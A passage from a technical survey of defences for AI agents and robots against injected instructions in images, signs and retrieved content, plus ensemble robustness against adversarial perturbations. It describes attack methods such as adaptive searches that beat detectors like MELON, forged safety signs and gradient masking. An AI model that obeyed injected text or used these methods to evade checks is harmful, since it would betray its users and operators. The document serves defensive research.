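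The check is well suited to detecting many transferable patches because they either hide the arm from the model or make it perceive something like a second one. Wang, Xu and Li report that the check detected such patches accurately, improved task success in simulation and worked on a real robot. They also tried two adaptive attacks, one that preserved the robot's appearance and one that kept the measured distance small. Both made the patches less harmful. But the check would probably miss a perturbation like ADVEDM's, which removes a single object and leaves the rest of the scene intact, because the arm would still appear where the sensors locate it.

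## Defences against readable instructions

A robot can check a camera image against its joint sensors, but no sensor measures whether a sign is genuine. Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sign that tells a car to turn right. In one scene a roadblock lies ahead, and the car should obey. In another the sign concerns parking, not the car's route. In a third an attacker has placed the sign to make the car drive off a cliff. The words are the same in all three scenes, so a defence needs other information to tell them apart.

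Chang and colleagues distinguish two errors. An agent *fails closed* if it ignores a sign it should have obeyed, for example by following the user's command and hitting a roadblock. It *fails open* if it obeys a sign it should have ignored. Either error can cause a crash, although engineers often use "fail closed" for a safe default, such as a gate that locks when the power goes out.

Attack success rates measure only failing open, when an agent obeys a sign it should ignore. An agent that ignored every sign would have a rate of zero, and GPT-5 came close to this in Chang and colleagues' tests. A full test of a defence therefore has to include signs that the agent should obey, which most studies leave out.

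### Warnings, plan checks and masked text

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated their sorting-robot experiment with three simple defences, running 1,800 trials for each defence on each model. The first was a warning in the prompt to ignore instructions in the scene. The second was a plan check, in which the same model received the photograph, the command and the finished plan in a separate call, and corrected the plan if it did not follow the command. The third was text masking, in which a program painted over any lettering it found in the photograph before the model received the image.

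| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Plan check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Attack success rates in the experiments of Samarakoon and colleagues.*

The 6.7% for GPT-4o includes some complete failures. When the command contained the full sorting rule, GPT-4o obeyed two of the 20 notes every time, despite the warning. Those 60 trials make up about half of the attacks that still succeeded. The warning would give little protection against an attacker who knew which notes to use.

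Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the warning helped Gemini more than GPT-4o because Gemini already tended to mention a note and reject it, whereas GPT-4o usually resisted notes without mentioning them. Qwen fits this explanation less well. It also mostly resisted notes without mentioning them, yet no attack on it succeeded with the warning, although few had succeeded without it.

The plan check has the same weakness as the evaluator in Wu and colleagues' web agents, because the checking model receives the same photograph, with the note still in it. On the sorting table, the check still blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, perhaps because it tests only whether a plan follows the command. The notes that got past it on Gemini mostly appealed to safety. On GPT-4o, most claimed authority and were used when the command stated the full rule.

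Masking stopped every attack in these tests, and all three defences left the robot's ordinary performance unchanged. However, masking would interfere with tasks that require reading, such as handling medicine bottles. A developer could leave the bottles' labels unmasked, but an attacker could then write instructions on a bottle.

Chang and colleagues measured this drawback on a photo-editing agent built on GPT-4o. Some of their pictures contained a notice that the agent should respect, such as a ban on changing a copyrighted image. Without a defence, the agent followed between 17% and 65% of these notices, depending on their wording. A filter that removed every instruction in a picture blocked all the misleading text, but the agent then followed none of the notices.

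### The same ideas against dictated replies

The notes on the sorting table were fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues tried simple defences against a stronger attack, their Repeat-After-Me method, which searches for text that makes a model begin its reply with a particular tool call. They tested seven defences on three commercial models:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
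| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Instruction to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Instruction to call only tools the user requests | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Strong image compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered transcript | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered transcript with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

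*Success rates for the exact tool call in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.*

No defence brought the rate close to zero on all three models. Telling the model to call only tools that the user had requested worked fairly well on Claude and Gemini but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. The weak result on GPT-5.5 is surprising because the instruction quoted the attack's typical opening words as an example of what to ignore.

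Blurring the image had the opposite pattern, almost stopping the attack on GPT-5.5 but leaving Gemini vulnerable in more than half of the cases. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in another experiment, when they varied the size of the lettering. In an 8-pixel font, the attack succeeded in 5% of cases on GPT-5.5, 7% on Claude and 76% on Gemini. Blurring does little to protect a model that reads small or blurred print well, and it may cause other models to misread the document. The comparison reports only attack success, not how many ordinary questions the models could still answer.

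For the last three defences, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote out the text in the image. In the filtered versions, it left out anything that looked like an injected instruction, but the main model still received the original image, including the instruction. This probably explains why the filtered transcript did so little without a warning. The full transcript was the most consistent defence, although it contained the attacker's text. The researchers placed a notice before and after it saying the data was untrusted. They did not test the full transcript without these notices, so the notices may account for most of the benefit.

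Chen and colleagues created all the attack images on undefended models, so the table shows how well existing attacks carry over to a defended model. An attacker who repeated the search with the defence in place would probably do better. Samarakoon and colleagues likewise reused their original notes and left optimised ones to future work.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop injected instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

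In their automated attacks, a language model proposes texts, a program tries them on the defended system and scores the results, and the scores guide the next proposals. In one version, the model rewrites the most promising texts. Another version also uses the scores to train the model. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

Two of the defences rely on careful prompting, like the warnings given to the sorting robot. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model processes it last. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, succeeded against these defences in as few as 1% of cases. The automated search raised this to more than 95% against both. One successful text presented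 the harmful action as a step the agent had to take before it could complete the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little against such a text, because the harmful action appears to be part of what the user wants.

Training models to disregard injected instructions was not much more effective. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training for image classifiers, which also failed when it used a fixed set of attacks instead of generating new ones at every step.

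Another common defence uses a separate detector to block suspicious text before it reaches the model. The search could use the detector's confidence score after each attempt. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases against three detectors and in 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notes.

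MELON runs the agent once as usual and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again on the same retrieved material, but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the instruction for them probably came from the material. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how the defence worked. When the attacking model was given this information, it soon produced texts that told the agent to do nothing harmful if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

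These percentages measure how often a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and many attempts can find a text that works. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But failure to find an attack is weak evidence of security. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

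The experiments used text rather than pictures, but the lesson probably applies to the warnings and transcripts that Chen and colleagues tried, because those defences also depend on a model interpreting hostile text correctly. Repeat-After-Me already includes a similar search.

### An observer, a judge and a planner

All of these defences treat injected text as something to suppress. Chang and colleagues designed one that is also meant to make agents obey helpful signs. It divides the decision among three calls to a vision-language model:

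1. The observer receives the picture and writes down every instruction, sign, watermark or symbol in it, without deciding whether any of them matters.
2. The judge receives this list and the user's request, together with safety rules for the kind of work the agent does. It classifies the text as helpful, such as a legitimate prohibition, or misleading, such as an attempt to give the agent a different task.
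3. The planner writes the plan. If the judge has classified the text as helpful, the planner follows the text and no longer receives the user's request. Otherwise it has orders to ignore the text and follow the user.

| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Misleading text, defended | Helpful text, no defence | Helpful text, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
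| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

*How often agents followed the text in a picture, in the experiments of Chang and colleagues.*

The agents seldom followed misleading text even without the defence, so the defence did more to improve their response to helpful text. Without it, five of the seven models ignored at least nine in ten helpful notices.

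The defence worked least well with DeepSeek, which followed only 38% of the helpful text and never followed notices against changing a picture. Its judge made the right decision in 71% of cases, compared with 89% or more for the other models. The defence seems to need a model that can judge such conflicts well, which a small model running on a robot may not be able to do.

Chang and colleagues also tested the observer and the judge separately. With only the observer, the agents followed misleading text more often on six of the seven models. The rate rose from 5.5% to 36% on Gemini and from 11.5% to 29% on Claude, probably because the observer turns words in a picture into typed text, which models follow more readily. With only the judge, Gemini and Claude followed almost none of the helpful text, but GPT-4o followed 97% of it.

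The full design withstood more persuasive wording. On the photo-editing agent, seven kinds of injected text succeeded in at most 5.3% of cases, and the agent still followed 81% to 100% of the helpful notices. But the researchers had developed these wordings for the undefended agent. An adaptive attacker would write text that the observer copies faithfully and the judge then misclassifies as a genuine safety notice. The attacker would gain a lot from this, because the planner then follows the injected text with no competing request from the user.

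False prohibitions are likely to be especially difficult to defend against. In one demonstration, the unprotected agent drove past a "Road Closed" sign, while the protected agent stopped. The protected agent would presumably also stop for a convincing fake. In another, a robot arm stopped work because of a phrase in a nearby artwork, and the defence correctly classified the phrase as irrelevant. A forged warning that the object the robot is supposed to move has wet paint would be relevant, and the defence could not tell from the wording that it was forged.

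Chang and colleagues say their design has a double guarantee. As one part of it, they argue that the attacker's task becomes harder because the same text has to get past both the observer and the judge. This may be true, but all three roles use the same underlying model, so a text that deceives one may well deceive another. An ensemble of different models might do better.

The other part is a certificate from randomized smoothing, which covers only small pixel changes and therefore no signs. It also doesn't seem to cover the noise in the researchers' own tests, which changed brightness by up to 16 steps. In the earlier smoothing example, changing every value by only four steps produced a change 19 times the certified radius. Perturbations computed with full access to Qwen2.5-VL still succeeded against the three-part design in 34% to 56% of cases. Ordinary image compression cut success to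 between 3% and 8%, even for noise designed to survive it, so a developer would want to combine compression with the three-part design. The design also needs three model calls instead of one, and the delay could matter in a moving car.

### Turning untrusted text into a picture

The observer made several agents less safe by turning pictures into text. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the reverse as a defence, called Pictionary. When a web page, e-mail or document reaches the agent as text, Pictionary converts it into a picture of black letters on a white background. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text.

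The idea depends on models responding differently to typed instructions and instructions in pictures. The researchers gave six vision-language models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, with one typed and the other in a picture. Each model followed nearly all the instructions in pictures when nothing contradicted them. When the two conflicted, the models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the typed one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models being trained mainly on typed instructions, as Chen and colleagues also suggested.

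This seems to conflict with what Li, Kang and colleagues found, which is that harmful requests to a household robot succeeded more often when they appeared on a wall than when they were typed. But refusing a harmful request and choosing between two instructions are different behaviours, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training has made both weaker for pictures. If so, a picture is less likely to override a user's task, but a model may also be less likely to refuse the harmful content in it.

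Against seven fixed kinds of attack, Pictionary lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged on all ten models tested. On AgentDojo, the success rate fell from 29% to 8% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 83% to 42% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues then followed the advice of Nasr and colleagues and attacked the defence directly. They used two automated methods, optimised separately for text and for pictures, and paid seven experts for 144 hours of attacks. They pooled all the attacks and tried each one on six models doing simulated banking tasks.

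| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

*Share of test cases in which at least one of the pooled attacks succeeded, in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.*

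Pictionary's benefit was large on Claude Haiku and almost absent on Gemini Flash Lite. It was also small on the two most resistant models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Their percentages match counts out of 42 cases, which would make each improvement a single case. There is little evidence that Pictionary adds much protection for a company that already uses Claude Opus or GPT-5.5.

The defence only slightly reduces performance on tasks that require just the general sense of a text. On simulated customer-service work, it reduced the share of completed tasks by about one to two percentage points. On programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku from 66% to 57%. An edit to a program has to match the existing code exactly, so one misread character can ruin it. Pictures also cost more to process than text, although the measured total cost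 never more than doubled.

Pictionary offers no protection when the hostile content is already a picture, such as a screenshot, a scanned invoice or a robot's camera image. Most attacks on agents that see are of this kind. Repeat-After-Me's success on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also shows that text in pictures can be dangerous to the same models, although the banking test put the picture in a tool's output rather than the user's message. Pictionary's images are safer than a stranger's in one respect, because the operator's software draws them. The attacker chooses the words but not the pixels, and so cannot add a computed perturbation.

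The protection might also disappear as models change, because it relies on models being poor at following instructions in pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions converted into pictures, with no attacks among them. Attacks through pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Developers may unintentionally cause the same effect when they teach a model to operate screens or obey road signs. A robot that has to respond to genuine signs needs to be good at following instructions it sees.

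### Limiting what untrusted content can trigger

Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do if its model is deceived. CaMeL, a design from 2025, places a layer of ordinary software between the model and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the agent's plan as a program written in a restricted version of Python. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data in the call came from and whether the rules allow that use. CaMeL needs no access to the model's weights, so a company can use it with a closed model. It also doesn't have to recognise hostile wording, unlike the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

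Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The company might allow the amount to come from the invoice but require the account number to come from its own list of suppliers. An instruction hidden in the invoice could lead the model to propose a payment to the attacker's account. The software would reject that payment however the instruction was worded, because the account number came from the invoice.

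Checking individual tool calls is more precise than using a sandbox, which gives a program access to some resources and not others. If a sandboxed agent may send e-mail at all, an injected instruction can make it send confidential data in a plausible message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that checks on individual calls can use the origin of the data to block such a message while allowing others.

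The rules do not stop attacks that work within them. In the example, the attacker can still inflate the amount, because the rules let the invoice determine it. A hostile web page can still produce a false summary, which the user may then act on. An agent allowed to choose any of four backpacks can still choose the one with the doctored photograph. The false facts that Liu, Wang and colleagues inserted into robots' records would be similarly hard to block, because a planner has to use information about its surroundings to act.

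Rules are also hard to write for agents that work from pictures. An invoice has a few fields with clear roles, but an agent that operates a screen may have to choose every click from a screenshot that mixes the user's own data with text from strangers. For the sorting robot, a rule could let the photograph determine where the banana is but require the choice of basket to come from the operator's command, so that the notes on the table could no longer change which basket it uses. That would work if the operator named the blue basket, but if the operator only asked the robot to sort everything sensibly, it would have to get more of its plan from the scene.

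To handle safety signs, a developer could let text in the scene make a robot stop or slow down, but never start, speed up or change its destination. The robot would then obey a genuine "Road Closed" sign and ignore an attacker's instruction to drive on. An attacker could still stop it with a fake sign, and stopping is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing or in the air.

CaMeL's rules are also only as reliable as the software that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because the type of a value can change while a program runs, errors can redirect the program unexpectedly, and a program can inspect and alter itself. These features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Zhang and colleagues note that designs of this kind can offer stronger guarantees than other defences, sometimes provable ones, but take a lot of work to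 build and integrate.

### Developers' own figures

AI companies also test their models against injected instructions and publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario.

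How reassuring this is depends on what the percentage counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts, and the attempts are independent, the attacker succeeds at least once in a scenario with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 0.56.$$

The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives more than 98%. In practice some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the successes would probably cluster in fewer of them.

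Either way, the fivefold improvement between the two models is substantial, and it comes from a test that used adaptive attacks rather than a fixed list. The test covers coding agents, whose hostile input is mostly text in files and web pages, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that reads screenshots or a robot that reads signs. It also doesn't measure whether the model still follows the instructions in its surroundings that it should follow. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the figure no longer describes its newest models.

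## Ensembles with diverse decision boundaries: the theory and the record in image classifiers

Chang and colleagues' defence uses a single model for all three roles, whereas several different models might not share the same weakness. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly with perturbations and image classifiers, which only assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. An ensemble combines several classifiers by voting or by averaging their outputs. Each classifier has its own decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where its answer changes from one class to another. If these surfaces run in different directions, a perturbation that moves a photograph across one of them may leave it on the correct side of the others.

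### One step across several boundaries

An attacker can look for a perturbation that crosses enough members' decision boundaries at once. For linear models, it is easy to calculate how much larger that perturbation has to be than one made for a single member.

Suppose that three linear classifiers vote on the basket for the banana. Each gives the correct basket the same positive score, called the margin, and chooses a wrong basket if the margin falls below zero. Each gradient has length 1, so a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction lowers that classifier's margin by $\varepsilon$. Two of the classifiers have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ with cosine similarity $c$. The best single step against both goes in the direction $-(g_1+g_2)$. Because $\|g_1+g_2\| = \sqrt{2+2c}$, it lowers each margin by

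$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

If the two gradients are identical, $c$ is 1 and both margins fall by $\varepsilon$. If they are perpendicular, $c$ is 0 and both margins fall by about $0.71\,\varepsilon$, so the attacker needs a step $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times as long to reduce them by the same amount. Fooling these two classifiers is enough to win the vote, because they outnumber the third.

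Adding members increases an ensemble's robustness only slowly. Fooling $k$ classifiers with perpendicular gradients takes a step $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as fooling one. To change the majority vote of nine classifiers, an attacker must fool five, which takes a step about 2.2 times as long. Making the step ten times as long would require 199 voting members, or 100 if the ensemble averages their scores.

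Most experiments limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the perturbation, which makes diversity somewhat more useful. The earlier linear example had 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 1. An attacker can reduce that score to zero by changing every pixel by about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. If two such classifiers have unrelated weights, the signs of their weights match at about half the pixels. Changing only those pixels lowers both scores half as fast, so the attacker needs to change each one by about 5.1 levels. A person would still hardly notice the change.

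Gradients that point in partly opposite directions would give more protection. With $c = -0.5$, the step has to be twice as long, and with $c = -1$, no single step can lower both margins. But the gradients of a large ensemble can't all strongly oppose one another. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so the average cosine between $N$ gradients is at least $-1/(N-1)$, which is −0.5 for three members and only −0.11 for ten. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) concludes that pushing the gradients of a large ensemble apart amounts to making them perpendicular. Adam and Speciel expect independently trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients already, but *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) shows two networks, trained identically from different random starting weights, whose gradients on a picture of a frog point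 in almost the same direction.

Adam and Speciel measure diversity by the share of all directions in which a small step lowers every member's confidence. For two members it is

$$R = \frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. For $N$ perpendicular gradients it is $1/2^N$, or about one direction in a thousand for ten members. This sounds more reassuring than it is, because an attacker with the weights computes a harmful direction instead of picking one at random. The measure also ignores how strong the members are. Adam and Speciel point out that three copies of one adversarially trained classifier have a share of 1/2, compared with about 1/8 for three ordinary classifiers, yet the copies may be harder to attack.

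In their white-box tests on small images of digits and clothing, ensembles with a lower share tended to resist attacks better. But projected gradient descent with larger perturbations usually succeeded regardless of how they trained the ensemble. They also counted an attack as successful only if every member gave the same wrong answer.

### The first diversity penalties

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gave early evidence that combining defences might not help. It examined three combinations. In two, the designers had chosen the components to complement each other, and the third joined three independent defences. An adaptive attacker could defeat every component and every combination with small perturbations.

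Nobody had trained those components to have different weaknesses. Two methods from 2019 trained the members of an ensemble this way by adding a diversity term to the usual training objective.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked directly on the gradients. If $J_i$ is the error of member $i$ on image $x$, their gradient alignment loss is

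$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_i,\, \nabla_x J_j)\big).$$

The exponential gives the most similar pairs of gradients the greatest weight. Training minimises this loss together with the members' average classification error, so it makes the gradients less similar while keeping the classifiers accurate.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes perturbations on a separate ensemble. The attacker knew the training data and the members' architecture but not their weights. The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, which are small standard classifiers. With changes of up to about eight brightness steps, one strong attack left the ordinary ensemble correct on 10% of pictures and the diverse one on 50%. On clean pictures, the ordinary ensemble was 89%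 accurate and the diverse one 84%. With changes three times as large, the diverse ensemble was correct on only 12%.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, diversified the members' wrong answers instead. A classifier usually gives a little probability to classes other than its first choice. For a photograph of a dog, one network might divide the remainder among car, frog and ship, and another among plane, truck and cat. If an attack then made both networks abandon "dog", they might choose different wrong classes. The method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), rewards

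$$\alpha\, H(\bar F) + \beta \log\det\big(M^\top M\big).$$

Each column of $M$ holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if all the columns are perpendicular and 0 if two are the same. $H(\bar F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how widely its probability is spread across the classes. Without this term, the best solution would give the correct class all the probability, leaving no wrong-class probabilities to diversify. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms.

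Pang and colleagues tested ADP against white-box attackers, who had the weights of the whole ensemble. An ordinary ensemble of three networks classified 6.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under projected gradient descent with changes of up to about five brightness steps, while the ADP ensemble classified 30.4% correctly. Unlike gradient alignment, ADP therefore seemed to protect against such attackers. It also slightly raised accuracy on clean pictures.

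### When the attack fails but the weakness remains

Later tests contradicted this result. Pang and colleagues' attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, which left little room to correct a bad step. *TRS* (2021) repeated the test with 50 steps, and the ADP ensemble classified only 0.1% of pictures correctly. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 50 steps from five random starting points and found 0.4%.

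A search can miss a harmful perturbation because it takes too few steps or because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. Suppose the developer of the linear sorting robot rounded its score to a whole number. Tiny changes in the image would almost never change the rounded score, so its gradient would be zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent would have no direction to follow. But the perturbation from the earlier example would still lower the original score from 1 to −0.57, which rounds to −1, and the robot would choose the red basket. An attacker could find that perturbation on a copy without the rounding and transfer it to the robot. Real defences can mask gradients less obviously, for example by making them very small, erratic or random.

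One warning sign is a transfer attack that does better than a white-box attack. An attacker with the weights can try anything an outsider can, so their best attack should be at least as good. When Yang and colleagues tested ADP with eight networks, accuracy was 4.9% under the white-box attack but 0.4% under transfer attacks. The white-box attack had therefore missed successful perturbations, and they suggest that gradient masking explains why.

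A weak attack can also make an ensemble look more secure than it is. *TRS* tests an ensemble trained only to have perpendicular gradients. The ensemble classified 56% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after a single large gradient step that changed pixels by up to about five brightness levels, but none after fifty smaller steps within the same limit.

ADP also failed against a 2020 adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which started with a picture that the ensemble already misclassified and searched for a smaller change that still worked. Bui, Le and colleagues objected in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that the starting perturbation was unfairly large. It allowed changes of up to 38 brightness steps, while the defence had been trained against at most 13, and it reduced accuracy to 0.1% by itself. But a large start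 is not unfair in itself, because such an attack then reduces the change, and only the size of the final perturbation matters. The 50-step tests, which never exceeded the small limit, also support the conclusion that ADP alone gives little white-box protection.

The same problem appeared in a different kind of ensemble in 2024. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, which feeds a single network noisy versions of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. A team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr then showed that the randomness and the way the defence combined predictions masked the gradients. Their adaptive attack removed most of the defence's apparent robustness.

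### DVERGE and the attacker's knowledge

Yang and colleagues argue that gradient alignment and ADP measure the wrong kind of diversity. Classifiers often rely on faint patterns that help predict the class but mean nothing to people, and networks trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same patterns. A perturbation that imitates such a pattern can therefore fool them all. Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE to make each network rely on different patterns from the others.

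Training uses pairs of unrelated pictures, for example a dog $x$ and a ship $x_s$. For member $j$, DVERGE changes the ship slightly until one of the network's internal layers responds as it would to the dog:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \big\|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f_j^{\,l}$ is the output of layer $l$. To a person, the result still looks like a ship. DVERGE then trains all the other members to classify it as a ship, so they learn not to share member $j$'s mistake. The members take turns, and the method picks a new layer at random for each pass through the training data.

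Unlike adversarial training, this method doesn't require a network to resist attacks on itself. But training three networks this way takes 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for an ordinary ensemble.

In a three-network ensemble trained with DVERGE, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one network also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% with ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three networks with gradient alignment. But in a five-network DVERGE ensemble that Yang and colleagues trained with larger perturbations, 79% of the attacks on one network also fooled another.

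They then tested whole ensembles against three attackers. The first computed perturbations on ordinary ensembles, the second trained a copy of the defence as a surrogate, and the third had the target ensemble's weights.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Transfer from ordinary ensembles | Transfer from a copy of the defence | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | – | 0% |
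| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

*Accuracy of ensembles of eight networks on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, with changes of up to about eight brightness steps.*

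In the transfer tests, the researchers made 30 altered versions of each picture and counted the ensemble as correct only if it classified all of them correctly. DVERGE kept most of its accuracy against the first attacker even under this strict test. About half of that protection disappeared when the attacker trained a copy of the defence, which requires the training data and method but not the target's weights. The white-box attack removed most of the rest. In a separate check with smaller perturbations, running the white-box attack for 1,000 steps instead of 50 changed DVERGE's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so the remaining robustness probably isn't due to stopping the attack too early.

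Diversity still makes attacks much harder for an outsider who cannot obtain a good surrogate, and DVERGE loses only about three percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 15 for adversarial training. Against an attacker who has the weights, however, adversarial training alone does far better. Adding DVERGE to it improved accuracy on clean pictures and under transfer attacks but reduced white-box accuracy from 49% to 41%. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks of limited size have to divide their capacity between learning robust patterns and learning diverse ones.

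### Smoothness as well as different gradients

The linear calculation assumes that a gradient stays the same as the image changes. In real networks, the gradients of two ensemble members can be perpendicular at the original image but similar a few steps away. Their decision boundaries can even lie close together when their gradients differ almost everywhere. *TRS* therefore trains the members to have different gradients and to be smooth, which limits how quickly each gradient changes.

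It also proves an upper limit on transfer. For two models $F$ and $G$ and a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$, the probability that both choose the attacker's class is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

$\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average errors on clean pictures. $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest error that either model would have on a clean picture if the attacker's class were the correct answer. $B$ is the maximum gradient length, $\beta$ caps how fast the gradients change, and $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input. The limit applies only to perturbations small enough to keep the denominator positive.

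The square root is the same as in the linear example because the proof also depends on how closely one direction can match two gradients. Replacing identical gradients with perpendicular ones lowers the factor in brackets only from 2 to about 1.71, or 15%, while halving the length of the gradients would halve the whole term. Making each model less sensitive can therefore reduce this term more than making the models different.

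The training method adds two penalties for each pair of models:

$$\lambda_a \left|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F, \nabla_x \ell_G)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|_2\Big).$$

Here $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ are the two models' errors, and $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty uses the absolute value because models with exactly opposite gradients would contradict each other rather than just differ. The second penalises the gradients at the steepest point found near the picture.

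White-box tests on CIFAR-10 show how much each penalty contributes. Under 50 steps of projected gradient descent, the figures are:

| Training method | Changes up to about 2.5 brightness steps | Changes up to about 5 brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient alignment | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients only | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus short gradients at the original picture | 15.7% | 0.5% |
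| Full TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

*Accuracy under white-box attack in the experiments of* TRS.

Perpendicular gradients gave no protection by themselves, and penalising long gradients only at the original picture helped little with the larger changes. The full method was clearly the best in the table, but it still failed on about 85% of pictures at the larger limit. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles kept about 60% accuracy under a similar attack with that limit. Those ensembles were less accurate on clean pictures, and the results come from separate studies, so the comparison is only rough.

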